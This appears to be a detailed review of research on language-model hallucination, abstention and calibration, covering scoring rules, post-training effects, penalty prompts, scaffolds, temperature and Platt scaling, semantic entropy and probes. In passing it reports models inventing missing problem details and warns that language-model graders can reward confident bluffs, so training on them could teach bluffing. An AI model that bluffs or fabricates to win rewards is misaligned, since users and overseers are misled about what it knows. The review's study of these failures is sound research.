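GPT-5 lost 7 percentage points of right answers and 30 of wrong ones. Most users would take that trade, but on an accuracy leaderboard it looks like a decline. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, it chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.)

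This shows how a scoring rule can discourage developers from adopting a useful fix. It doesn't show that training under a different rule would produce a model that guesses less, because Kalai and colleagues trained no models. One of their examples also suggests that the pressure from leaderboards is not overwhelming. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors, even though its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

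### What later training does to a model

If the incentive argument is right, models should get worse at expressing doubt during post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. An early sign came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

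Newer comparisons help show which stage of training makes models overconfident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published the intermediate stages. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was on average 9 percentage points higher after training on preferences between replies than after the earlier fine-tuning on example replies, and it rose in all four families. Accuracy hardly changed. One temperature setting per model removed most of the difference, which suggests that preference training had inflated the probabilities without destroying the information in them.

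Retraining sometimes improves calibration more than temperature scaling does. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested both on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose ECE was 0.195 after preference training. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.113, while fine-tuning for calibration lowered it to 0.024. The fine-tuning had to reward accuracy too, because training for low ECE alone produced a model that guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost perfect calibration.

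Calibration also matters for questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary detail, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog without mentioning its weight. The datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always declining. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of three maths and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question in each problem.

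They counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Their main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have. A small language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Model size had almost no effect on how well Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell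 on another. In some cases the model invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

Both of those models learned to reason by imitating written-out solutions, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open model, through its successive training stages. Fine-tuning on example replies and training on preferences generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, where the fine-tuning caused a sharp drop. The final stage, RLVR, reduced abstention. The effects of post-training therefore depend on the stage. Preference training seems to harm calibration while helping models decline some kinds of question, and the clearest harm to abstention comes from RLVR, which rewards only correct answers.

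The reasoning models' working often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to state it. This supports the view that the fault lies in the model's disposition, not its knowledge. Scaffolding could also use the doubt, since an outside component could read it and act on it.

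These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may abstain better. GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA is some evidence of this, although all SimpleQA questions have answers.

### Whether models obey a stated penalty

A line in the prompt might counter a bad incentive from training, if telling a model about the penalty is enough to make it abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, but they doubted that it fixed the underlying weakness.

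The four models in the SimpleQA experiment responded to stated penalties by abstaining more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a prompt that asks the model how confident it is, states the payoffs and lists principles of honest communication. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini with no special instructions answered 97% of the questions and was wrong on 53% of those. Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered only 29% and was wrong on 22% of those. The full prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.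 With it, the model answered 56% of the questions and was wrong on 35.5% of those.

Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, where the expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model that followed the rule with accurate estimates would have been wrong on at most 30% of its answers. GPT-5 mini came fairly close. With the prompt, it withheld nearly two thirds of its wrong answers and kept four fifths of its right ones. A program that kept the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better, with 32% wrong. For the other two models, the prompt did better than the program.

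Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and chose one that worked. A user could do the same, but would need questions with known answers to compare the wordings.

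Moon's experiments show that a prompt can make models more cautious without making them respond correctly to the penalty for errors. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention in the small open models from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

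Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer, so the model didn't have to judge its own confidence. The 3 to 8 billion parameter models still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the supplied probability, but their decisions about their own answers hardly changed. For such models, a better confidence estimate would not be enough unless something other than the model applied the threshold.

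Training didn't reliably solve this either. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at thresholds it had not seen. The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when asked to keep replies to a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at 0.75, almost all of which they had previously declined. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, and Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which models each trained for one fixed penalty outperformed an externally applied threshold when penalties were high. One recipe on small models can't settle what training can teach, but it does show that a model can learn to abstain in training and then stop abstaining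 when the prompt changes slightly.

### The regress

The second argument for training is that a scaffold made of language models can have the same flaw it is meant to correct. Suppose a developer doesn't trust a model to know when it needs evidence, and so adds one call to decide whether to search, another to decide whether the retrieved passage settles the question, and a third to audit the answer. The right response to each call is sometimes "I can't tell", but the models handling these calls were rarely rewarded for that response in training. If the auditor approves answers when it is unsure, adding a second auditor doesn't help, because it will have the same habit. The developer eventually needs a component that admits when it can't tell, and it would be simpler to train the first model to do that.

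In terms of Aksu's rule for the worth of a check, the argument implies that a model checking answers from its own kind of model will accept wrong ones about as readily as right ones. The SimpleQA results allow a rough test, because the same model wrote both answers and compared them. GPT-5's check accepted about 86% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 2.7. The multiplier is also about 2.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.3 for Grok 4 and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on about a third of the questions without a check, which may have left fewer obvious guesses to catch.

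So the regress is less serious than the argument implies. A model that guesses will often guess differently the second time, and comparing two answers is easier than producing the right one. The check uses a sign of uncertainty that the model doesn't act on when it answers only once. But it missed about a third of the wrong answers from three of the models, and two thirds from the fourth. These are presumably mistakes that the models have learned well, so further consistency checks would mostly miss them too.

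Training also faces a regress, because something must grade the answers it rewards. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, four of which use language models as graders, and warn that such graders may occasionally mark a confident bluff as correct. Training a model on rewards from such a grader could teach the model to bluff.

Ordinary code, such as the unit tests that Aksu prefers, ends the regress wherever it can do the checking. Code can also enforce a threshold that a model ignores. Moon took each small model's P(True), adjusted it using questions with known answers, and had a program release the model's answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. The system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, so it answered less often as the stakes rose. The program guaranteed that a higher threshold would never produce more answers, but it did not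 guarantee that the probabilities were accurate. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and used it on PopQA, whose questions are more obscure, the system scored worse at 0.75 than one that never answered.

Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it can't answer most of what people ask. Developers can most easily build a trustworthy training reward for questions that code can check, so scaffolding and training rely on many of the same checks. A check in a scaffold protects only the answers it is run on, whereas a model that learns to admit doubt on checkable questions might also do so on questions that no program can check. The case for training depends heavily on whether that habit carries over.

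## The case that neither is enough alone

A third camp thinks that scaffolding and training each leave a gap the other has to fill. Training can add facts to the model, but never all of them, so a scaffold has to look up the rest. To do that, the scaffold needs some sign that the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues make this argument most fully in a position paper from May 2026, whose only new data come from a simulation.

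### Storing facts and knowing which are missing

They start with short factual questions that a model answers without tools. A model can improve at these by storing more facts or by getting better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. They argue that most progress so far has come from storing more facts, and they support this by plotting recent models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most models decline few questions and get many wrong. Those that make fewer errors decline far more often and lose correct answers by doing so. No model combines high accuracy with few errors.

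The plot shows models at a single point in time, so it can't show where past gains came from. GPT-5-mini also looks like a partial exception. It made far fewer errors than o4-mini with only slightly lower accuracy, which would be hard to do without some ability to tell which questions it would get wrong.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't fully separate their true answers from their errors. They point out that probes for truthfulness work poorly on new kinds of question, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. Models trained to confess their own misbehaviour reported deliberate violations, but this did not extend to factual errors. Yona and colleagues think this is because a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of.

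Other researchers think the internal signal of truth exists and that current probes are too crude to find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single signal could cover every rare fact. Neither side can settle this yet, because failing to find a signal doesn't show that it is absent.

### What it costs to avoid errors

In Yona and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.71. They drew 25,000 confidence scores, a quarter of them for wrong answers, from two overlapping distributions chosen to resemble Nakkiran and colleagues' results. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that only the overlap could cause the loss. They report that the loss would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and under 5% only at 0.95 or above, but they don't explain how they obtained those two figures.

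The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. In the simulation, the model answers 36% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declines the other 59%, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Limiting errors to 5% of the answers given would mean losing many more correct answers. We can roughly estimate that loss with the textbook assumption that the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the stated AUROC.

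| AUROC | Right answers lost, per Yona and colleagues | Bell curves, errors at 5% of all questions | Bell curves, errors at 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% | 11% |

The bell curves give results close to the published figures, so the result doesn't depend much on the shapes used in the simulation. They also show why storing more facts still helps. At an AUROC of 0.71, a model that started with 10% errors would lose 22% of its right answers in cutting errors to 5% of all questions, compared with 52% for a model that started with 25% errors.

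The range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues take as typical comes from older models. One of their sources found that GPT-4 (2023) reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. Another measured 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini (2024) when it wrote biographies. A third source, also from 2024, averaged 0.79 across 30 pairings of model and task, using semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

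Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment gives a rough update using models from the second half of 2025. Under the bell-curve assumption, its consistency check results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, 0.78 for Grok 4 and 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5. One crude check on one set of questions is thin evidence, but it suggests that these models were still in or near the old range.

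### The lower bound for calibrated models

Yona and colleagues also appeal to theory, including a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved before the work on birthdays and guessing. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets:

share of outputs that are false ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

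Here n is the number of training documents. The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. As in the later work, miscalibration means a departure from the statistics of the training text, not a high ECE.

Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. Suppose a model is trained on a million such posts, half of which state a fact found nowhere else, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 50% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 49%, of the lunches it writes about will be invented. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats the two subtracted terms as negligible for realistic amounts of data.

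The proof assumes an unchanging world, training documents drawn independently from it, no errors in those documents and at most one relevant fact in each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true (a looser version allows limited differences). This last condition restricts the theorem to arbitrary facts, which a model can't guess from the rest of the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example, because no rule determines it and a model can learn it only by seeing it. The theorem doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or made-up references to published papers, whose titles usually appear many times in the data.

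Kalai and Vempala warn that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". In their setup, a reply that states no fact never counts as false. A model could write "I don't know" in place of every lunch it had never seen, which would raise its miscalibration to about 50% and reduce the lower bound to zero. The theorem doesn't rule out looking things up either, and they consider a fact database a justified remedy for errors about facts that the training text repeats, even if developers build the database from that same text.

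The theorem also lends little support to the conjecture about separating truths from errors. It limits only what a calibrated model writes, so it leaves open whether the model can recognise its errors afterwards. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which models detect their own hallucinations, and see no conflict with their result. The conjecture therefore depends on the measured AUROC values and the failures of probes.

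### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. They measure this with two quantities. Confidence is based on the model's repeated answers to the same question, and decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim judging only by its wording. In practice, a language model makes this judgment in place of a reader.

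confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model replies that a singer was born in 1961, and 4 of 10 further attempts give a different year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "She was born in 1961", a reader might think the claim is 95% likely to be true, and faithfulness is 0.65. If it writes "Possibly 1961, but I'm not sure" and the reader thinks the claim is 60% likely, faithfulness is 1. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues average the score evenly across levels of confidence. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence then scores 0.5, and they report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

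Hedging lets the user keep the right answers. If a model has 100 answers at a well-calibrated 60% confidence, abstaining discards 60 right answers, while stating them all without hedging produces 40 confident errors. With hedging, the user gets all 100 and knows to check them. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hunch. They also think the goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report its own state, whether or not that state matches the world.

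Hedging leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged. Yona and colleagues redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a hedged mistake no longer counts as one. The user then has to check the hedged answers, which suits a person who has time. A program that must either use an answer or reject it still faces the original trade-off between using wrong answers and rejecting right ones, unless it has another option, such as search.

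This is why they want the model's awareness of its own uncertainty to control how it uses tools. A model that could accurately judge its own confidence could answer from memory when confidence is high, search when it is low, and express doubt when a page contradicts a high-confidence answer. Without that ability, the scaffold has to decide using other signals, such as the type of question. They suggest that tests of agents should penalise searching for facts the model can already recall, or trusting a source that conflicts with its knowledge, even when the final answer is right.

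Training a model to be calibrated is awkward because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows at the time. If a fixed training example has "I don't know" as its answer, a model that does know the answer learns to express false doubt. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of drawing on its own uncertainty.

### When the model is consistently wrong

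As simulant D2 objected earlier, a model that repeats the same wrong answer can sound certain and still count as faithful. Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

This matters more if honest mistakes are common, and the SimpleQA results suggest that they are on hard questions. When a model gave the same answer twice, that answer was wrong 13% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. More than two attempts would expose some of these errors, but a user who took "I'm sure" to mean "this is right" would still often be misled.

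Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.2-3B to state a confidence that matched its consistency over ten answers. Its ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432, because the model was consistent far more often than it was right. Training a model's confidence to match only its consistency can therefore make calibration much worse. This was one small model, and a quarter of the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so larger models may do better.

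The objection also weakens the proposal for agents. A model that is confidently wrong about simulant D2 would have no reason to search. Even if it found the official correction, a test that penalised trusting sources over its own knowledge might discourage it from changing its answer, because it can't distinguish a false belief from knowledge. Yona and colleagues criticise scaffolds that rely on fixed rules, but a rule of always opening the official text would catch this error. A sense of uncertainty can save searches where the model's confidence is reliable, but fixed rules are still needed where it isn't.

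### Training a model on its own checks

Hedna and colleagues got much better calibration from a different signal. Their method, SECL, updates the model's weights using P(True), a check that a scaffold could run, in which the model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Models tend to approve whatever answer they see, so SECL also has the model judge several alternative answers and scores its own answer relative to those. On Llama 3.2-3B, this comparison reduced the check's ECE from 0.161 to 0.065.

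SECL then moves the model's stated confidence a small step towards the check, without needing the correct answers. If the stated confidence is 90% and the check gives 30%, the gap is 60 points. SECL caps this at 15, halves it, and trains the model towards 82.5%. A frozen copy of the original model runs the check, so the target doesn't drift as the weights change. The updates go into a small adapter and accumulate from question to question. To save computation, SECL trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when a shift in the model's token probabilities suggests that the subject has changed.

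Hedna and colleagues ran four small models through 2,000 questions on maths, general knowledge, science and misconceptions:

| Model | ECE, before → after SECL | AUROC, before → after SECL | AUROC of the check itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.650 |
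| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78%, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Hedna and colleagues emphasise that SECL was better calibrated than the check it learned from. But AUROC fell for three of the four models, and for all four, the check separated right from wrong answers better than SECL did. After training, the Brier scores ranged from 0.222 to 0.254, while always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning roughly how often the model is right overall.

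SECL thus does little about the problem that Yona and colleagues consider central. Someone deciding which answers to trust would do better to run the check as a scaffold, which takes about six passes through the model per question, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 for SECL. SECL also depends on the check being better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues found no such advantage in Qwen 2.5-3B, and SECL didn't improve that model. When they reversed the order of the subjects, SECL's reduction in ECE for Llama 3.1-8B shrank from 63% to 16%.

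### Aids that disappear after training

A scaffold can also help a model learn and then be taken away. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, add written advice to a model's prompts during reinforcement learning and remove it before testing. The advice addresses a weakness of RLVR. In the common form they use, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that task. With a chance p of success on each of G attempts:

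chance of a mixed group = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, on average only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. If advice raises the success rate to 30%, that share increases to about 94%.

Every ten training steps, a stronger teacher model, GPT-5.5, reads the student's attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and writes new advice. In a text-based household game, for example, the student kept trying to heat objects with a coffee machine or a stove, so the teacher told it to use the microwave. The system then tests each piece of advice on tasks held back from training. The microwave advice raised success on heating tasks from 7% to 40%, so the teacher adopted it. The teacher dropped another piece of advice that did worse than giving no advice.

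Without any advice at test time, a student with 1.5 billion parameters completed 93.9% of the household tasks, compared with 86.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a student with 3 billion parameters that answered questions by searching, the average score rose from 42.1% to 46.1% over seven sets of questions, five of which it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues took the scores for ordinary reinforcement learning from earlier work instead of rerunning the training, so differences in setup may account for some of the gain. Some may also come from the much stronger teacher's knowledge.

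The results depended heavily on how the advice was chosen and used. Success on the household tasks fell to 78.6% with a fixed set of advice from another project and to 79.8% when the teacher's advice wasn't tested, both well below ordinary reinforcement learning. It was only 86.0% when the student received advice on every task, probably because it never practised without advice.

These results show that a temporary scaffold can teach a model lasting skills, including how to search, but not that it can teach a model to recognise when it doesn't know something. Zhang and colleagues report no measure of calibration or abstention, and the search student was rewarded only for matching the correct answer, so it could still earn a reward by guessing.

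## What calibration layers can and cannot correct

A calibration layer uses signals from a model without changing the model itself. The simplest layers rescale a number the model produces. Others use repeated answers or the model's activations, and these can sometimes improve discrimination as well as calibration.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

When a model chooses among fixed options, it gives each option i a raw score z_i, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

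probability of option i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum over all options j of exp(z_j ÷ T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Developers pick the T that gives the correct options the highest probability on a set of labelled questions. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that this tends to lower ECE, although it doesn't minimize ECE directly.

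Platt scaling suits answers that are simply right or wrong. It takes one score c for each answer and fits two numbers, a and b:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

Here a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. With two outcomes, temperature scaling is the special case where b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

The shift matters when a model is badly overconfident. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. A temperature of 2 halves these log odds to 1.47, which is a confidence of 81%. Higher temperatures bring the confidence closer to 50% but never below it, so no temperature can correct a model that is right only 30% of the time when it says 95%. Platt scaling can correct it by subtracting 3.79 from the log odds, which gives a confidence of 30%.

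This limit affects small models in practice. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on 22 model-task pairs. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, a set of school science questions, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. In eight pairs, the best temperature was the highest in the search range.

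The same comparison included isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. It was about as well calibrated as Platt scaling, but it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. That leaves an operator with fewer places to set a threshold for answering.

### Why rescaling doesn't improve discrimination

A short proof shows what such layers can't do. Let f be any strictly increasing function, applied to every confidence.

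1. For any two answers with confidences x and y, f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y, and f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y.
2. AUROC depends only on which answer in each right–wrong pair has the higher confidence, or whether they tie, so f leaves it unchanged.

A layer can produce a low ECE without making the confidences more informative. Suppose a model is right 63% of the time, and a layer replaces each confidence c with 0.625 + 0.01c. Every confidence now lies between 62.5% and 63.5%, so ECE is at most 0.005. But the layer leaves the answers ranked in the same order, so the new confidences are no more useful for picking out wrong answers.

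Hedna and colleagues saw something close to this when they tried Platt scaling as an alternative to their own method. In one case it gave every answer a confidence between 56% and 61%. ECE was 0.021, but AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. They describe this as a fall in AUROC, which an increasing function can't cause. The fitted slope may have been negative, which would reverse the order of the answers.

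A low ECE after fitting a calibration layer is weak evidence that a confidence signal is good. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied models that interpret the activations of other models. Fitting a layer on a random half of the data gave nearly every confidence method a low ECE, including methods whose raw confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, because the layer had learned the accuracy from the labels. Only AUROC still distinguished the good methods from the bad.

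The proof covers a single function of a single confidence, which excludes some layers, including temperature scaling when there are more than two options. Temperature scaling never changes a question's top option, but it can change how questions rank by confidence in that option. Suppose a model gives its options 63%, 18.5% and 18.5% on one question, and 51%, 49% and almost nothing on another. At a temperature of 2, the top options have 48% and 50%, so the second question now ranks higher. This can't happen with only two options. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, found that raising the temperature improved Gemma-31B's ECE on several sets of questions and barely changed AUROC.

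Fitting a separate function for each subject can change the order of the answers by much more. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 questions about food law and gets 50 right, and states 80% on 100 questions about geography and gets 80 right. Its AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.34, because the less reliable answers have the higher confidence. Separate functions can lower the law answers to 50% and leave the geography answers at 80%, which raises AUROC to 0.66. Answers within each subject still share the same confidence, so the whole gain comes from knowing which subject each question belongs to. The developer needs labelled answers in both subjects to fit the functions.

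The remaining way to avoid the limit set by the proof is to add a signal that the confidence doesn't contain. A separately trained verifier adds one, and Damani and colleagues compared such a verifier with a model trained for calibration. Layers that need less compute search the model itself for the extra signal.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) brought wide attention to semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

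First, the system samples several answers, ten in their main experiments. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgment. Finally, the system estimates the probability p of each meaning and computes:

semantic entropy = −(sum over meanings of p × ln p)

The standard version estimates p from token probabilities. A simpler version counts the answers in each group instead, so it works without access to those probabilities, and it performed about as well.

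Suppose someone asks which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, three name KRAS G12D, and one names something else. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 if they all had the same meaning, whether or not that meaning was correct.

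In 2024, semantic entropy was the best general method that Farquhar and colleagues tested. Its average AUROC was 0.79, a figure that Yona and colleagues also cite, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long superseded. The method could also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, it counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

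Farquhar and colleagues said they aimed only at arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and not at errors that a model has learned from its training data. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example of the second kind. A model was asked "What is a third divided by a half?" It divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6, but the correct answer is two-thirds. It did the same in further samples, so the semantic entropy was 0.

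Later tests measured how much this matters. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. They mixed right answers with errors of one kind at a time, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, on trivia and science:

| Signal | AUROC when errors vary | AUROC when errors repeat |
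|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy went from the best training-free signal to the worst. Its score can fall below 0.5 because the repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little.

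Larger models won't necessarily remove the problem. Within the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. In some datasets, according to *Semantic Energy* (2025), the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its samples agreed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

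### Probes and new subjects

A probe has the same form as Platt scaling, but it uses thousands of activations in place of one score:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. Researchers fit w and b on questions with known answers. A probe can improve AUROC because h can contain information missing from the model's stated confidence. It also needs only one pass through the model, while semantic entropy needs about ten.

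A probe may learn what errors look like in one subject and fail in another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on selected neurons in six subject areas, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier on all six areas. Average AUROC was 0.783 in the area a classifier had trained on and 0.563 in the others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found near-random performance outside the training data for both simple probes and more elaborate detectors. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a new kind of probe beat an ordinary one in most tests on familiar data, but neither transferred reliably when trained on two question sets and tested on a third.

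Other probes have transferred better. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe reading many layers together still works in domains missing from its training set. Tan and colleagues' probes lost only a few points when moved between trivia and science. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026), which read the activations of a separate observer model, reached 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another benchmark but did less well on dialogue and summaries. Transfer is probably easier when the new task resembles the old one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 study of detectors found failures even between similar sets of questions.

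A probe that ranks answers well in a new subject may still need new labels to reset its threshold for flagging them. *Grounding Probes* found that the default threshold was further off after transfer, so an operator who kept it would flag too many answers or too few.

Probes seem to transfer much more easily to a different model's answers than to a different subject. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on text from other models. Someone who uses a closed model could therefore run its answers through an open model and probe the open model instead.

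### Combining the two signals

If semantic entropy misses repeated errors and probes catch some of them, using both should help. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets, one on trivia and two on biomedicine. They trained a probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. A second small classifier then combined the probe's output with the entropy.

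They judged the result by selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its estimated risk is below a threshold. An operator chooses a target, such as errors in at most 10% of the answers given. The system found the loosest threshold that met the target on 150 labelled questions, and the researchers then measured the error rate on 150 others. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it can hide failures at the strict thresholds that matter most for safety.

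Entropy alone failed in this way. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical set BioASQ, no entropy threshold brought errors below about 15% unless the system declined nearly everything, because many answers have an entropy of exactly zero. If 20% of those are wrong, even the strictest threshold leaves a 20% error rate. The probe gave these tied answers different scores, so combining it with entropy lowered the minimum error rate.

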